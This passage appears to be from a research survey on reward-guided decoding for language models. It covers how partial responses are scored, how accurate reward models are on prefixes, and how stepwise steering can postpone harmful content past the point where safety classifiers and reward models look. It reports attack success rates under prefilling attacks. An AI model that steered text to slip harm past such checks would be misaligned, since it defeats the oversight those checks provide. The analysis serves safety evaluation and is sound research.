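Nobody can calculate soft values exactly for text of realistic length because, as Rashid and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper, the number of continuations grows exponentially. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to write, the sum has about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms. Methods that train the language model can avoid this problem by working with whole responses. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two ways of training towards this target. The token-level method needs the soft value of every prefix, while the response-level method needs only the final reward and the soft value of the prompt. A decoder that chooses between prefixes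 can't avoid the problem this way, because it has to compare responses before they are finished.

*Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the soft value also connects two of the simpler scores, approaching the expected reward as β becomes very large and the best reachable reward as β approaches zero. Lowering β strengthens the steering and gives a prefix's best endings more weight in the soft value.

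A decoder that adds scores to log-probabilities needs the gaps between candidates' scores to be the right size, as well as the candidates to be in the right order. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, prove that a token score rewards shifts in probability in proportion to the action values only if, at each prefix, it equals a constant plus a positive multiple of those values. If three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2, scores of 0, 1 and 4 rank them correctly but favour the third token too strongly.

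Nguyen and colleagues also tested a score that measures how much a hint, available only during training, changes the probability of a token. Several training methods treat this score as an action value. Averaged over whole solutions to contest mathematics problems, it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. On biology questions, with a different model and the correct answer as the hint, it did so between 81% and 92% of the time. These results show that a score with a plausible derivation can track success in one setting and fail in another, though this score did not come from a reward model.

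### Two prefixes, four scores

Suppose a decoder must choose between two prefixes of the same length. After prefix P, the base model writes an ending with a final reward of 9 or one with a final reward of 1, with equal chance. After prefix Q, the final reward is always 6. The soft value of P with β = 1 is

log( 0.5 · e⁹ + 0.5 · e¹ ) ≈ 8.3

The other scores need only simple arithmetic:

| Meaning of the score | P | Q | Preferred prefix |
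|---|---|---|---|
| Expected final reward | 5 | 6 | Q |
| Best reachable reward | 9 | 6 | P |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 8.3 | 6 | P |
| Worst case | 1 | 6 | Q |

The table doesn't include the quality of the text so far because the endings don't determine it. P might read better or worse than Q.

All four scores use the same final rewards and the same probabilities, so they would disagree even if each were perfectly accurate. The soft value's ranking also depends on β, with P scoring higher when β is below about 7.7 and Q scoring higher when it is above that.

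The better prefix depends on how the rest of the response is generated. If the base model finishes it without further steering, P's average reward is 5 and Q is the better choice. If the decoder samples two endings and keeps the better one, P leads to a reward of 9 three times out of four, which raises its average to 7 and makes it the better choice. The target distribution with β = 1 favours high rewards even more strongly. If the base model is equally likely to write P and Q, the target gives P a probability of 91%, and after P it makes the ending with reward 9 about 3,000 times as likely as the other. If a decoder used soft values to choose P and then stopped steering, its average reward would fall back to 5.

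In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a similar example to argue against scoring prefixes by expected reward. One prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, and the other always leads to 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so a decoder guided by them discards the start of the best response. They argue that a prefix score shouldn't depend on the base model at all, because steering is meant to improve the base model. They propose scoring each prefix by the best reward reachable from it, and prove that this ranks every prefix of the best response at least as high as any other prefix. This holds because the best response is reachable from each of its own prefixes, and no prefix can lead to anything better.

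The proof doesn't account for how hard the best response is to find. Suppose the ending worth 9 had a probability of one in a million, and P otherwise led to a reward of 1. The best reachable reward would still be 9, so the decoder would choose P, but it would end up with a reward of 1 unless it could search very well. P's soft value with β = 1 would fall to about 1.0, so a decoder using soft values would choose Q. This is a good reason to keep the base model's probabilities in the score, even when the aim is to improve on the base model.

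The worst case matters most when a low reward indicates dangerous content. If the ending worth 1 contained working instructions for a weapon, a developer might well insist on Q, even if the decoder nearly always found the ending worth 9.

### Score consistency

Another approach is to ask what property would make a simple decoder work, without first deciding what the score means. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, propose a condition called score consistency. For any two finished responses y and z to the same prompt, padded to the same length, and for every prefix length t,

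if r(y) ≥ r(z), then r(first t tokens of y) ≥ r(first t tokens of z)

In other words, if one response ends up with the higher score, it must never have been behind along the way.

Xie and colleagues prove that choosing each token by reward alone (greedy search) then finds the highest-scoring response, y*. Every possible first token begins some finished response, and none of those responses scores higher than y*. By the condition, no first token can score higher than the first token of y*, so greedy search picks that one. The same argument applies to each later token, given the tokens before it, and to blocks of tokens. The search must have the next piece of y* among its candidates, which real decoders don't guarantee because they usually consider only a few.

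The proof also assumes that there are no ties, and this turns out to be a serious restriction. In the example with P and Q, the condition has two consequences:

- The ending of P worth 9 beats the ending of Q worth 6, so P must score at least as high as Q.
- The ending of Q worth 6 beats the ending of P worth 1, so Q must score at least as high as P.

P and Q must therefore have the same score, so greedy search can't distinguish between them. If it picks Q, it can never reach the 9.

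The same thing happens whenever the rewards for two prefixes' endings overlap. A consistent score can put one prefix above another of the same length only if every ending of the first earns more than every ending of the second. If P's endings were worth 9 and 7, P could score higher than Q. But most openings in ordinary language can end well or badly, so a strictly consistent score would have to rate most of them equally. Rashid and colleagues' 2024 paper gives an extreme case, a score that stays at zero until the last token. For responses of equal length, this score satisfies the condition, but all its unfinished prefixes tie, so the decoder gets no guidance until the end.

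Greedy search can also succeed without consistency. Scoring each unfinished response by the best reward reachable from it violates the condition, because P gets 9 and Q gets 6 even though one of P's endings is worse than Q's. A greedy decoder using these scores would still choose P and then the ending worth 9.

Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfectly consistent score may conflict with human preferences, since the response people prefer overall may have the weaker opening. They found that existing reward models were far from consistent, and they use consistency as a training goal, balanced against a second reward model's scores for the partial text.

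## How accurate are reward models on unfinished responses when measured?

Xie and colleagues tested reward models for score consistency. They took pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one, cut both at the same length, and checked whether the reward model still scored the better one higher. It did so for 57% of pairs cut at 5 tokens and 60% of pairs cut at 50 tokens, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

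In similar tests since 2024, some researchers found that the score of an unfinished response predicts its final score well, while others found almost no relationship. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

They used two kinds of measure. Pairwise accuracy, as in the test above, is how often the higher-scoring prefix belongs to the response that people preferred. Correlation compares a prefix's score with the score that the same reward model gives the finished response. The Pearson coefficient is 1 if one score rises in a straight line with the other and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.42 means that the scores agree on the order of 71% of pairs and disagree on 29%.

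### The dispute

Speculative Rejection only works if drafts that score badly partway through usually score badly at the end. To check this, Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 drafts for one prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A reward model built on Mistral-7B scored each draft after 256 tokens and again when it was complete, and they found that the two scores were substantially correlated. They then calculated two correlation coefficients for each of 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of test instructions. They report positive correlations but plot the coefficients without stating an average.

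Li and colleagues also reported encouraging results in 2024 for reward models built on Llama, using HH-RLHF (the helpful-and-harmless comparisons that ARGS also used) and UltraFeedback (AI-labelled comparisons). When they cut responses where the base model became uncertain about the next token, accuracy was close to that for whole responses. Scores for these partial responses correlated strongly with the final score, more so than scores for pieces of fixed length. Scores after three quarters of a response followed the final score more closely than scores after one quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that an ordinary reward model approximates a value function when responses are cut at these points of uncertainty.

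Later that year, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) rejected the assumption behind both methods in *TreeBoN*. They generated several responses of up to 192 tokens to one AlpacaFarm prompt and found "barely any correlation" between the score for the first third of each response and its final score. Using Li and colleagues' rule to cut at a point of high uncertainty just before the one-third mark improved the correlation only slightly.

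Qiu and colleagues also tracked scores from sentence to sentence, using a different reward model. In one response explaining statistical variance, the first four sentences raised the score by 6.23 points. The fifth introduced a formula and ended in a colon, and the score fell by 6.13. It rose by 4.12 when the response began to define the symbols. This response had won a best-of-N selection, but a decoder that compared drafts at the colon might well have discarded it.

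The score also swings by several points in a second example, about Python. Both responses stop mid-sentence, and in both the score rises most in the last fragment. Best-of-N selection may have caused this, because it favours drafts whose scores happen to be high where the text stops.

The papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree as well. Quamar and colleagues generated responses of up to 128 tokens to 50 HH-RLHF prompts and scored them in blocks of 32 tokens. The Pearson correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third, and Kendall's tau rose from 0.42 to 0.84. They concluded that partial scores strongly predict final ones.

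The most recent measurement, from April 2026, is much less favourable. Nikulkov trained seven ordinary reward models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. A tenth of the pairs were held back for testing. The models picked the better response 84% to 94% of the time when given whole responses, but 48% to 60% of the time when given only the first half of each.

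| Source | Reward model | Data | Prefix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | Mistral-7B | AlpacaFarm: 1,000 drafts for one prompt, then 100 prompts | 256 tokens in the one-prompt test | Positive correlation |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-7B, Llama-2-7B | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback | Various, cut at uncertain points | Accuracy close to that for whole responses, strong correlation |
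| Qiu and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-7B | One AlpacaFarm prompt | One third | Barely any correlation |
| Xie and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary reward models | HH-RLHF pairs | 5 and 50 tokens | 57% and 60% accuracy |
| Quamar and colleagues, 2025 | DeBERTa, 0.3 billion parameters | 50 HH-RLHF prompts | 32 to 96 tokens of up to 128 | Pearson 0.51 to 0.97, tau 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Nikulkov, 2026 | Seven models, 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | About 8,000 Skywork pairs | One half | 48% to 60% accuracy |

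### Human choices or the model's own final score

The two results from 2025 may be compatible despite appearing to conflict, because Quamar and colleagues compared prefix scores with the reward model's own final scores, while Xie and colleagues compared them with human choices. Reward models often disagree with people even about finished responses. On HH-RLHF, an ordinary model that Nikulkov trained on the same data matched the human choice only 72% of the time.

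Suppose a prefix score orders 71% of pairs as the final score does, which is what a tau of 0.42 means, and the final score matches the human choice 72% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the prefix score matches the human choice when both steps are right or both are wrong:

0.71 × 0.72 + 0.29 × 0.28 ≈ 0.59

Quamar and colleagues' first block is 32 tokens long, and 59% lies between Xie and colleagues' figures for 5 and 50 tokens. The close match is partly luck, since the errors may not be independent and the two teams used different responses. But it shows that the same reward model can have both a correlation of about 0.5 and an accuracy of about 60%.

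Accuracy on prefixes needs to be compared with accuracy on whole responses. If 72% is the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on HH-RLHF, then 60% on prefixes is 10 of the 22 points available above guessing, which gives 50%. The best of Nikulkov's ordinary models also reached 60% on prefixes, but on data where those models scored over 93% on whole responses, so it gained 10 points out of more than 43.

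Short prefixes may also contain too little to judge. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges to compare prefixes. The models' choices matched the label for the whole response less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. A figure below 50% is odd, but it could arise if ties counted as disagreements or if the better responses tended to have weaker openings.

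The reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every length, more often than with the label for the whole response. So the scores may reflect the quality of the text already written more than how the response will turn out, which is what a decoder needs to predict.

### The final score includes the prefix

A prefix is part of the finished response, so its score can correlate with the final score even if it doesn't predict anything about the rest of the response. For example, suppose a reward model scores each of four blocks separately and adds up the scores. If the block scores are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the total after k blocks and the final total is √(k/4), which is 0.50 after one block, 0.71 after two and 0.87 after three.

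Quamar and colleagues found 0.51 after the first block, almost exactly what this model predicts. They found 0.97 after the third block, which is higher than the model's 0.87, but some responses may have ended by then. A response that ends within 96 tokens has the same score after the third block as at the end. The same problem could affect Sun and colleagues' results, because some drafts may have ended before token 256, and their method gives those drafts identical partial and final scores.

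In the imaginary case, nothing in the first block helps to predict the later ones, so the running total is the best possible guide to the final score, and no scorer could achieve a correlation above 0.50. A correlation of 0.5 might therefore be excellent or poor, depending on how much of the final score anyone could have predicted at that point.

By the third block, three quarters of the maximum length is used up, so little of the response is left to steer. Quamar and colleagues' method does most of its sampling in the first block, where they measured the weakest correlation.

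They justify this partly by the spread of the scores. When they sampled several candidates for each block, the variance of the scores fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. They take this to mean that the base model is most uncertain at the start, so extra samples find more varied openings. But if the scores of short fragments were mostly noise, they would also vary most at the start, and extra sampling would mainly select candidates whose scores were too high by chance. The variance alone therefore doesn't show that the scores contain real information, though the better results from sampling heavily at the start suggest that they contain some.

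### Pooling different prompts

Li et al. and Qiu et al. both tested a Llama-7B reward model and cut responses by the same rule, but they reached opposite conclusions about correlation. One difference is that Qiu et al. used responses to a single prompt, while Li et al.'s correlations apparently mix responses to many prompts.

Mixing prompts can make a useless score look excellent. Raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, so some prompts can have much higher scores than others for no good reason. Here is an invented example with three prompts and two responses to each:

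| Prompt | Response | Prefix score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 11 | 10 |

Over all six responses, the Pearson correlation is 0.97. But for every prompt, the prefix score is higher for the response that ends up worse. A decoder only compares responses to the same prompt, so it would choose the worse response every time.

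Mixing short and long responses in one sample can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that longer prefixes and longer responses score higher on average, so part of the correlation may come from length alone.

Pooling can't explain all of Li and colleagues' results, because their accuracy figures compare two responses to the same prompt, and accuracy on unfinished responses was also close to accuracy on whole ones. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating a separate correlation for each of their 100 prompts. Quamar and colleagues don't make clear whether they did the same for their 50 prompts.

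Results from a single prompt can also mislead. The 1,000 drafts in Sun and colleagues' example were apparently all responses to the question about hacking into a bank account. Some drafts refuse and others comply, which is often clear from the first sentence. For a request to explain variance, most drafts would probably begin similarly, so their openings would give a reward model less information to tell them apart. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation to differ from prompt to prompt. Their one-prompt result and Qiu and colleagues' result could both be correct.

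### The choice of reward model

Among Nikulkov's ordinary models, the larger ones scored higher on first halves. The four smallest Qwen models and the one Llama model scored between 48.0% and 52.3%, while the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters both scored 60.1%. With about 8,000 test pairs, chance alone would move a score by about one point either way, so the smaller models were close to guessing and the larger ones were clearly better. Nikulkov tested nothing above 32 billion parameters, and two larger models are not enough to establish a trend.

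The training data made little difference to accuracy on first halves. Nikulkov also trained one ordinary model on each of three datasets, HH-RLHF, Skywork and UltraFeedback, and tested each model on all three. The nine accuracies on first halves ranged from 48.9% to 53.8%, while those on whole responses ranged from 58% to 93%.

How researchers obtain the score may matter more. Nikulkov read the network's output at the middle token of a response, a position that ordinary training never uses. The DeBERTa model that Quamar and colleagues tested reads the whole text in both directions and always produces its score at the start of the input. Training therefore shaped that output, though only for finished responses. This difference might partly explain why Nikulkov's result was close to guessing while the DeBERTa model put 71% of pairs in the right order.

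Scores read at a single token are also unstable. For Nikulkov's Llama model, the score typically changed by about 3.0 points from one token to the next, and typically differed from the final score by only a little more, about 3.7 points. (These are root-mean-square figures, so large changes count more heavily.) For the largest Qwen model, the figures were 1.0 and 1.4. Qiu and colleagues saw similar rapid fluctuations in two responses. If the fluctuations are mostly noise, averaging the scores of several neighbouring tokens might recover information that a single score misses.

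The reward model also affects how soon score differences appear. Xie and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the two prefixes in a pair, ignoring which was higher. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter model, the gap reached 63% of its maximum after 15 tokens. A DeBERTa model needed 35 tokens to reach a similar level. They treat a large gap as a sign of confidence, but it can still favour the wrong response.

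### Do first halves give the answer away?

In the Skywork data, the first halves of responses contain enough information for reward models to judge them more accurately than the ordinary models did. Nikulkov retrained the same models so that their scores for prefixes would predict the final score, and the best of them picked the better response 88.9% of the time from first halves and 93.6% of the time from whole responses.

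These figures don't show which information the retrained models used. The first half of a response may contain a factual error or a refusal, which would be a good reason to prefer the other response. But if the preferred responses more often used headings, or came from a particular language model, a scorer could also learn to recognise their style without judging what they say.

The test might also reveal how long each full response is. Nikulkov cut each response at its own midpoint, so a 300-token half must come from a 600-token response. If people tend to prefer longer responses, a scorer can do well on the test by favouring the longer half, but that would not help a decoder compare candidates of equal length. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting both responses after the same number of tokens.

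Nikulkov's tests across collections offer a partial check. On first halves of Skywork responses, a Llama model retrained on Skywork was 84.6% accurate, compared with 71.4% for one retrained on UltraFeedback and 66.5% for one retrained on HH-RLHF. So some of what the first model learned was specific to Skywork, but much of it wasn't. Accuracy on whole responses fell in the same order (92.1%, 83.1% and 73.4%), so the drop isn't limited to prefixes. These tests can't rule out that the models rely on style, because people may prefer the same style in all three collections.

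A more direct test would be to have a language model rewrite both halves in one style, without changing what they say, and then score them again. If accuracy fell sharply, much of the original accuracy came from style. Another option is to use only pairs where the same model wrote both responses, with similar formatting and length. These pairs would also better resemble a decoder's candidates, which all come from one base model.

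### How accurate is accurate enough?

A correlation between partial and final scores can be high enough for one decoder but too low for another. If the correlation is 0.5 and both scores follow a bell curve, then of two random drafts, the one with the higher partial score also has the higher final score two times out of three.

If a decoder started with 1,000 drafts and stopped the half with the lower partial scores, it would keep the eventual winner about 97% of the time. The winner's final score is far above average, so its partial score rarely falls in the lower half, even with a weak correlation between the two. Speculative Rejection works roughly this way, but it repeats the cut and loses some more winners each time.

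A decoder that kept only the draft with the highest partial score would do much worse. On average, that draft's final score would be half as far above the mean as the highest final score. Segment methods that keep one candidate at each step are closer to this case, though they usually choose from far fewer candidates.

ARGS compares prefixes that are identical except for the last token, so the differences in expected final reward are usually small. The measurements in the table all compare separate responses, which may differ from the first word, so they are better evidence about dropping bad drafts than about choosing the next token. Sun and colleagues could be right that partial scores are good enough for their method, even if Nikulkov is right that an ordinary model's score at a given token is mostly noise.

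### What a fair test needs

A fair test would imitate the decoder's choice among prefixes for the same prompt. For each prompt, the base model would write several prefixes, the reward model would score them, and researchers would compare that ranking with the quality of the responses completed from those prefixes. They would measure the agreement for each prompt separately, then average it over many prompts.

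All the prefixes for a prompt should have the same number of tokens, so that length can't affect their ranking. To make results comparable across prompts, researchers could cut responses at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the typical length for each prompt. Responses that have already ended need separate treatment, because their partial and final scores are identical. To cover methods like ARGS, the test should also include prefixes that differ only in the last token.

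Each prefix also needs several continuations. In the earlier example, prefix P led to a final reward of 9 or 1 with equal chance and prefix Q always led to 6, so a perfect value function prefers Q by one point. But with only one continuation of each, P would score higher half the time, and the test would count the perfect value function as wrong. Averaging over several continuations removes most of this noise. Several continuations also show how much the final reward depends on the prefix, which limits how accurate any scorer could be.

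The number of continuations needed depends on how much the rewards vary. P's rewards have a standard deviation of 4, so the average reward over 16 continuations has a standard error of 4/√16 = 1, as large as the difference between P and Q. With 64 continuations, the standard error falls to 0.5. A test with hundreds of prompts needs fewer continuations per prefix, because errors on individual prefixes partly cancel out.

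The researchers must also say what writes the continuations, because the value of a prefix depends on it. They should score the finished responses with the same reward model, to see whether its scores for the prefixes predict its scores for the finished responses. They should also have people or an independent judge rate the finished responses, to see whether following the reward model leads to better ones.

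Correlation alone would miss errors of scale, which matter for decoders that add scores to log-probabilities. If a prefix score equals the expected final score, the actual final score minus the prefix score should average zero whether the prefix score is high or low. Nikulkov found that the retrained models met this condition only approximately, because responses with higher prefix scores tended to finish further above the predicted score.

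Such a test would take a manageable amount of compute. With 200 prompts, 8 prefixes per prompt at each of three lengths, and 16 continuations of each prefix, the base model would generate 76,800 continuations in total. Sun and colleagues' largest best-of-N baseline generated 3,840 responses per prompt, so it reached the same total after 20 prompts.

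## How can stepwise steering postpone or hide harmful content?

Random errors in prefix scores would weaken steering but wouldn't make responses more harmful. A decoder that chose between prefixes at random would produce harmful responses exactly as often as the base model does. Steering adds harm only if the errors inflate the scores of prefixes that tend to lead to harmful responses.

A guided decoder can fail in at least four ways, one of which is unrelated to unfinished text. People easily confuse these failures because the results look alike.

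### Four failures

The simplest failure is that a scorer can't see harm that the model hasn't written yet. Late harm is harmful content that appears only after the decoder has scored and kept a prefix. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector that looks for harm in the text so far may pass this prefix, because it contains no instructions yet. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, note that moderation models trained on complete responses tend to stop harmful ones late, since they judge better the more they have read. (Some classifiers try to forecast the harm instead, in the case of *ForeSight* (2026) from the model's internal state after a single token.)

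Harm can also build up gradually. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a response that presents ridicule as a list of suggestions in reassuring language. A safety classifier's risk score rose as the suggestions accumulated but didn't reach the alarm level until token 105 of 236. By then the user had received four suggestions. Six more and a closing reassurance would have followed.

Stepwise steering can make late harm more frequent, rather than just miss it, when it favours prefixes with a feature that raises their score and also makes a harmful ending more likely. A cautious opening may be such a feature. Harmless responses often contain warnings, so a reward model may learn to score them highly. But a language model may also be more likely to write a warning when dangerous content follows.

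A pleasant opening can also outweigh a harmful ending in the total score. In this case the reward model reads the whole response, harm included, and still rates it highly, because a single number has to cover tone, usefulness and safety. Best-of-N has this problem too. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, therefore train two models, one that scores helpfulness (r) and one that scores harmfulness (c), and rank responses by

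r − λ·c

The weight λ determines how much harm lowers a response's score. Suppose one response has r = 4 and c = 4, and another has r = 2 and c = 0. With λ = 0, the harmful response scores higher, 4 to 2. With λ = 0.6, the value that Chittepu and colleagues calculated for Llama-3.2-3B, the harmless one scores higher, 2 to 1.6. When they ran best-of-N with λ = 0, it chose highly harmful responses. Their λ only keeps the average c within a limit, so a few very harmful responses can still get through if the others are mild enough.

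In the last failure, the reverse of the others, the decoder drops a sound response because its opening looks bad. For example, an answer might begin "Vaccines cause autism. That claim goes back to a 1998 paper whose lead author misreported his data." The answer is misinformation if it is scored after its first sentence, even though the whole answer may be the best in the batch.

Safety classifiers that read text as it appears make similar mistakes. Kavumba and colleagues tested several on harmless replies that share a lot of vocabulary with dangerous requests, and the classifiers wrongly flagged 4.5% to 7.1% of them. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and two well-known classifiers tended to flag the responses before that point. The paper suggests that the classifiers may react to keywords. But the annotators found unsafe content in all 300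 responses, so the classifiers might also have correctly predicted it.

Heavy steering can damage responses that needed no intervention. In an experiment in *CARE* (2025), increasing the reach of a different steering method, contrastive decoding, cut the rate of harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of responses that needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to nearly zero. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) reports that the other steering methods in its comparison changed every response.

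### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Someone asks a model how to lose weight quickly, and the model uses two kinds of opening equally often. Prefix A advises the user to see a doctor first. It is harmless in itself, but in 30% of cases the answer goes on to recommend a dangerous fast. Prefix B goes straight to food and exercise. In 5% of cases the prefix itself contains harmful advice, and otherwise the whole answer is harmless.

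Without steering, 17.5% of the answers are harmful (half of 30% plus half of 5%). Suppose the reward model scores A higher for its cautious tone, so the decoder always chooses A and lets the base model write the rest. The share of harmful answers then rises to 30%, but the share of openings that contain harm falls from 2.5% to zero. Anyone who checked only the openings would conclude that the steering worked.

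| Decoder | Harm in the opening | Late harm | Total harm | Late harm among harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.5% | 15% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Redraws any opening with visible harm | 0% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Always chooses A | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Always chooses a harmless B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second decoder can't detect late harm either, but it does slightly better than no steering. The increase to 30% comes entirely from the preference for A. The last column distinguishes the two cases because it stays at 15.4% when a decoder only removes visible harm and rises when a decoder favours openings that lead to harmful text.

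Some reasonable scores would also rank A above B. The best-reachable-reward score that Rashid and colleagues proposed does so if the best answers after A are better than the best answers after B, just as it ranked prefix P above prefix Q in the earlier example. That ranking makes sense if the decoder can avoid the harmful endings later.

A serious objection to the 30% figure is that it assumes steering stops after the opening, whereas most decoders continue steering. If the decoder samples three independent candidates at the point where the answer might turn harmful, and the reward model detects the harm, all three are harmful only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Late harm would then be rare even though the decoder always chose A.

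Late harm can survive continued steering only if something else goes wrong. The reward model may fail to detect the harm when it appears, as with the reassuring ridicule. The prefix may already make every candidate harmful. For example, few continuations of "Here is the seven-day water fast:" are safe. Or the decoder may have too few candidates left. Quamar and colleagues used a schedule of 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates, so the decoder must accept whatever the base model writes in the last block.

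Quamar and colleagues chose such schedules because they think the first blocks mostly settle whether a response is harmful. Their results fit this view. Across eight base models, the front-loaded search beat the unsteered model in 84% to 91% of comparisons on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, while best-of-N with the same budget did so in 75% to 83%. They also name cases where the end might matter more, such as a plot twist in a story or the final return statement in a program.

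### How far the chess comparison holds

In the negative horizon effect, a chess program gives up pawns to push the loss of a bishop past the depth it searches. A decoder that prefers A does something similar when it writes a warning that pushes the harmful content past the point where the reward model scores the text, which raises the score.

The vaccine answer resembles the positive form, in which a chess program takes a small gain now and misses a larger one later. The decoder takes an opening that sounds good immediately and misses a refutation that would have scored better in the end. Chess has no counterpart to a pleasant opening that outweighs a harmful ending, because the result of a game doesn't depend on how well it began.

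The comparison is weaker than it looks, mainly because a language model has no opponent. In Berliner's position, White loses the trapped bishop because Black will find the pawn push that wins it, whereas a base model draws its continuations at random and doesn't search for the worst one. Sun and colleagues pointed out this difference when they compared Speculative Rejection with game-tree pruning. White's loss is certain, while harm after A in the example is a 30% risk. Delay can therefore prevent harm in text, if the response ends before the harmful part arrives.

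In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the last reply and may push towards harm. This makes a conversation more like chess than a single response is, with the user in something like the opponent's role, though most users aren't trying to make the conversation go badly. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, describe replies that earn similar immediate rewards but lead to conversations that differ in harmfulness.

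A decoder also can't invent a delaying move. A chess program may play any legal move, but a decoder only selects among the samples it gets, which limits how far it can shift the odds. If a fraction p of openings are of kind A and the decoder draws n candidates, at least one of them is of kind A with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and six candidates, this is 98%, so a decoder that prefers A nearly always gets it. With p = 0.05 it is 26%, which is five times the original rate, but most responses would still open some other way.

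Finally, a decoder usually can't revise text it has kept. A chess program tries out many lines before it commits to a move, but ARGS looks only one token ahead. *CARE*, however, can roll back and rewrite text that turns out to be harmful. This is of little use once the user has read the text, so such a system has to delay showing some of it.

Because text generation has no opponent, the horizon effect there can only be a change in probabilities. Whether it matters depends on how large the change is.

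### Safety tests of guided decoders

If steering by prefix scores postponed a lot of harmful content, guided decoders should do worse in safety tests than best-of-N, which scores only complete responses. These tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

Li and colleagues' 2024 paper on Cascade Reward Sampling reports the most worrying result. With Mistral-7B as the base model, ARGS raised the average reward from 5.05 to 8.85, but the model became less safe, with the attack success rate on SafeRLHF, a set of harmful requests, rising from 85% to 90%.

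But best-of-N also reached 88%, so prefix scoring can't be the whole cause. If the effects are additive, prefix scoring explains two of the five points. The other three presumably come from something that affects both methods, such as a reward model that scores full answers higher than refusals.

Li and colleagues also used only 200 SafeRLHF prompts, so ARGS gave just ten more harmful answers than the unguided model and four more than best-of-N. If the results for ARGS and the unguided model were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.3 percentage points, and the five-point increase could easily be chance. They measured reward on different prompts, from HH-RLHF, so the results don't show that the same responses gained reward and became harmful.

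Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, ran a harder test on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. They used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the response (for instance "Step 1:") and the model must continue from there. The table gives attack success rates from both papers. Zhang worked on both papers, so their results are not fully independent.

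| Test | Base model | No steering | ARGS | Best-of-N | Cascade Reward Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, 200 prompts | Mistral-7B | 85% | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| AdvBench, 520 prompts | Mistral-7B | 71% | 67% | 67% | 63% |
| SafeRLHF, 200 prompts | Llama-7B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| AdvBench, 520 prompts | Llama-7B | 100% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| HEx-PHI, prefilling | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 43.1% | 34.3% | 35.6% |
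| HEx-PHI, prefilling | Llama-3.2-3B | 67.8% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 60.5% |

ARGS made the model less safe in only one of six rows. It did about as well as best-of-N in most rows and clearly worse in one, with Llama-3.1-8B. Cascade Reward Sampling also scores prefixes, but it had a lower attack success rate than best-of-N in five rows. With Mistral-7B, it also reached the highest reward of any method, 12.49. A decoder can evidently score unfinished text and still make the model safer, at least when it scores whole segments.

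Lin and Zhang's own method does better still on HEx-PHI, reducing attack success with Llama-3.1-8B to 26.2%. It inserts a token where the base model is uncertain, chosen with the help of the reward model's gradients, then samples several versions of the segment and keeps the highest-scoring one. In a smaller comparison, removing the gradients left a plain segment-by-segment search, and attack success rose from 26% to 38%, so the inserted tokens seem to account for much of the method's benefit.

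The same experiments hint that stepwise decoders drop sound answers. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6.0% of the time without steering, 4.0% with ARGS, 4.4% with Cascade Reward Sampling and only 0.4% with best-of-N. This would be expected if some good answers had alarming openings. But best-of-N chose from 64 drafts, so it had many chances to find one that wasn't a refusal. The smaller model showed little difference between the methods.

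The ranking of methods changes from test to test. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) introduced SEA, which adjusts a response using reward-model gradients, and reported far less harm on AdvBench than best-of-N with 64 drafts. In Lin and Zhang's prefilling test with the larger model, SEA did worse than best-of-N, at 42.2% against 34.3%.

In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared methods using equal amounts of computation, again with a prefilling attack. At around 90 trillion operations, best-of-N had an attack success rate of about 50%, while two search methods that score prefixes had rates of about 70% and 80%. Qiu, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to calls to the scorer, which take computing time that best-of-N can use for more drafts. They didn't test whether the scorer also misjudged prefixes, so the gap isn't strong evidence that it did. Their published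 rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests about 32 prompts, and each response had at most 32 new tokens.

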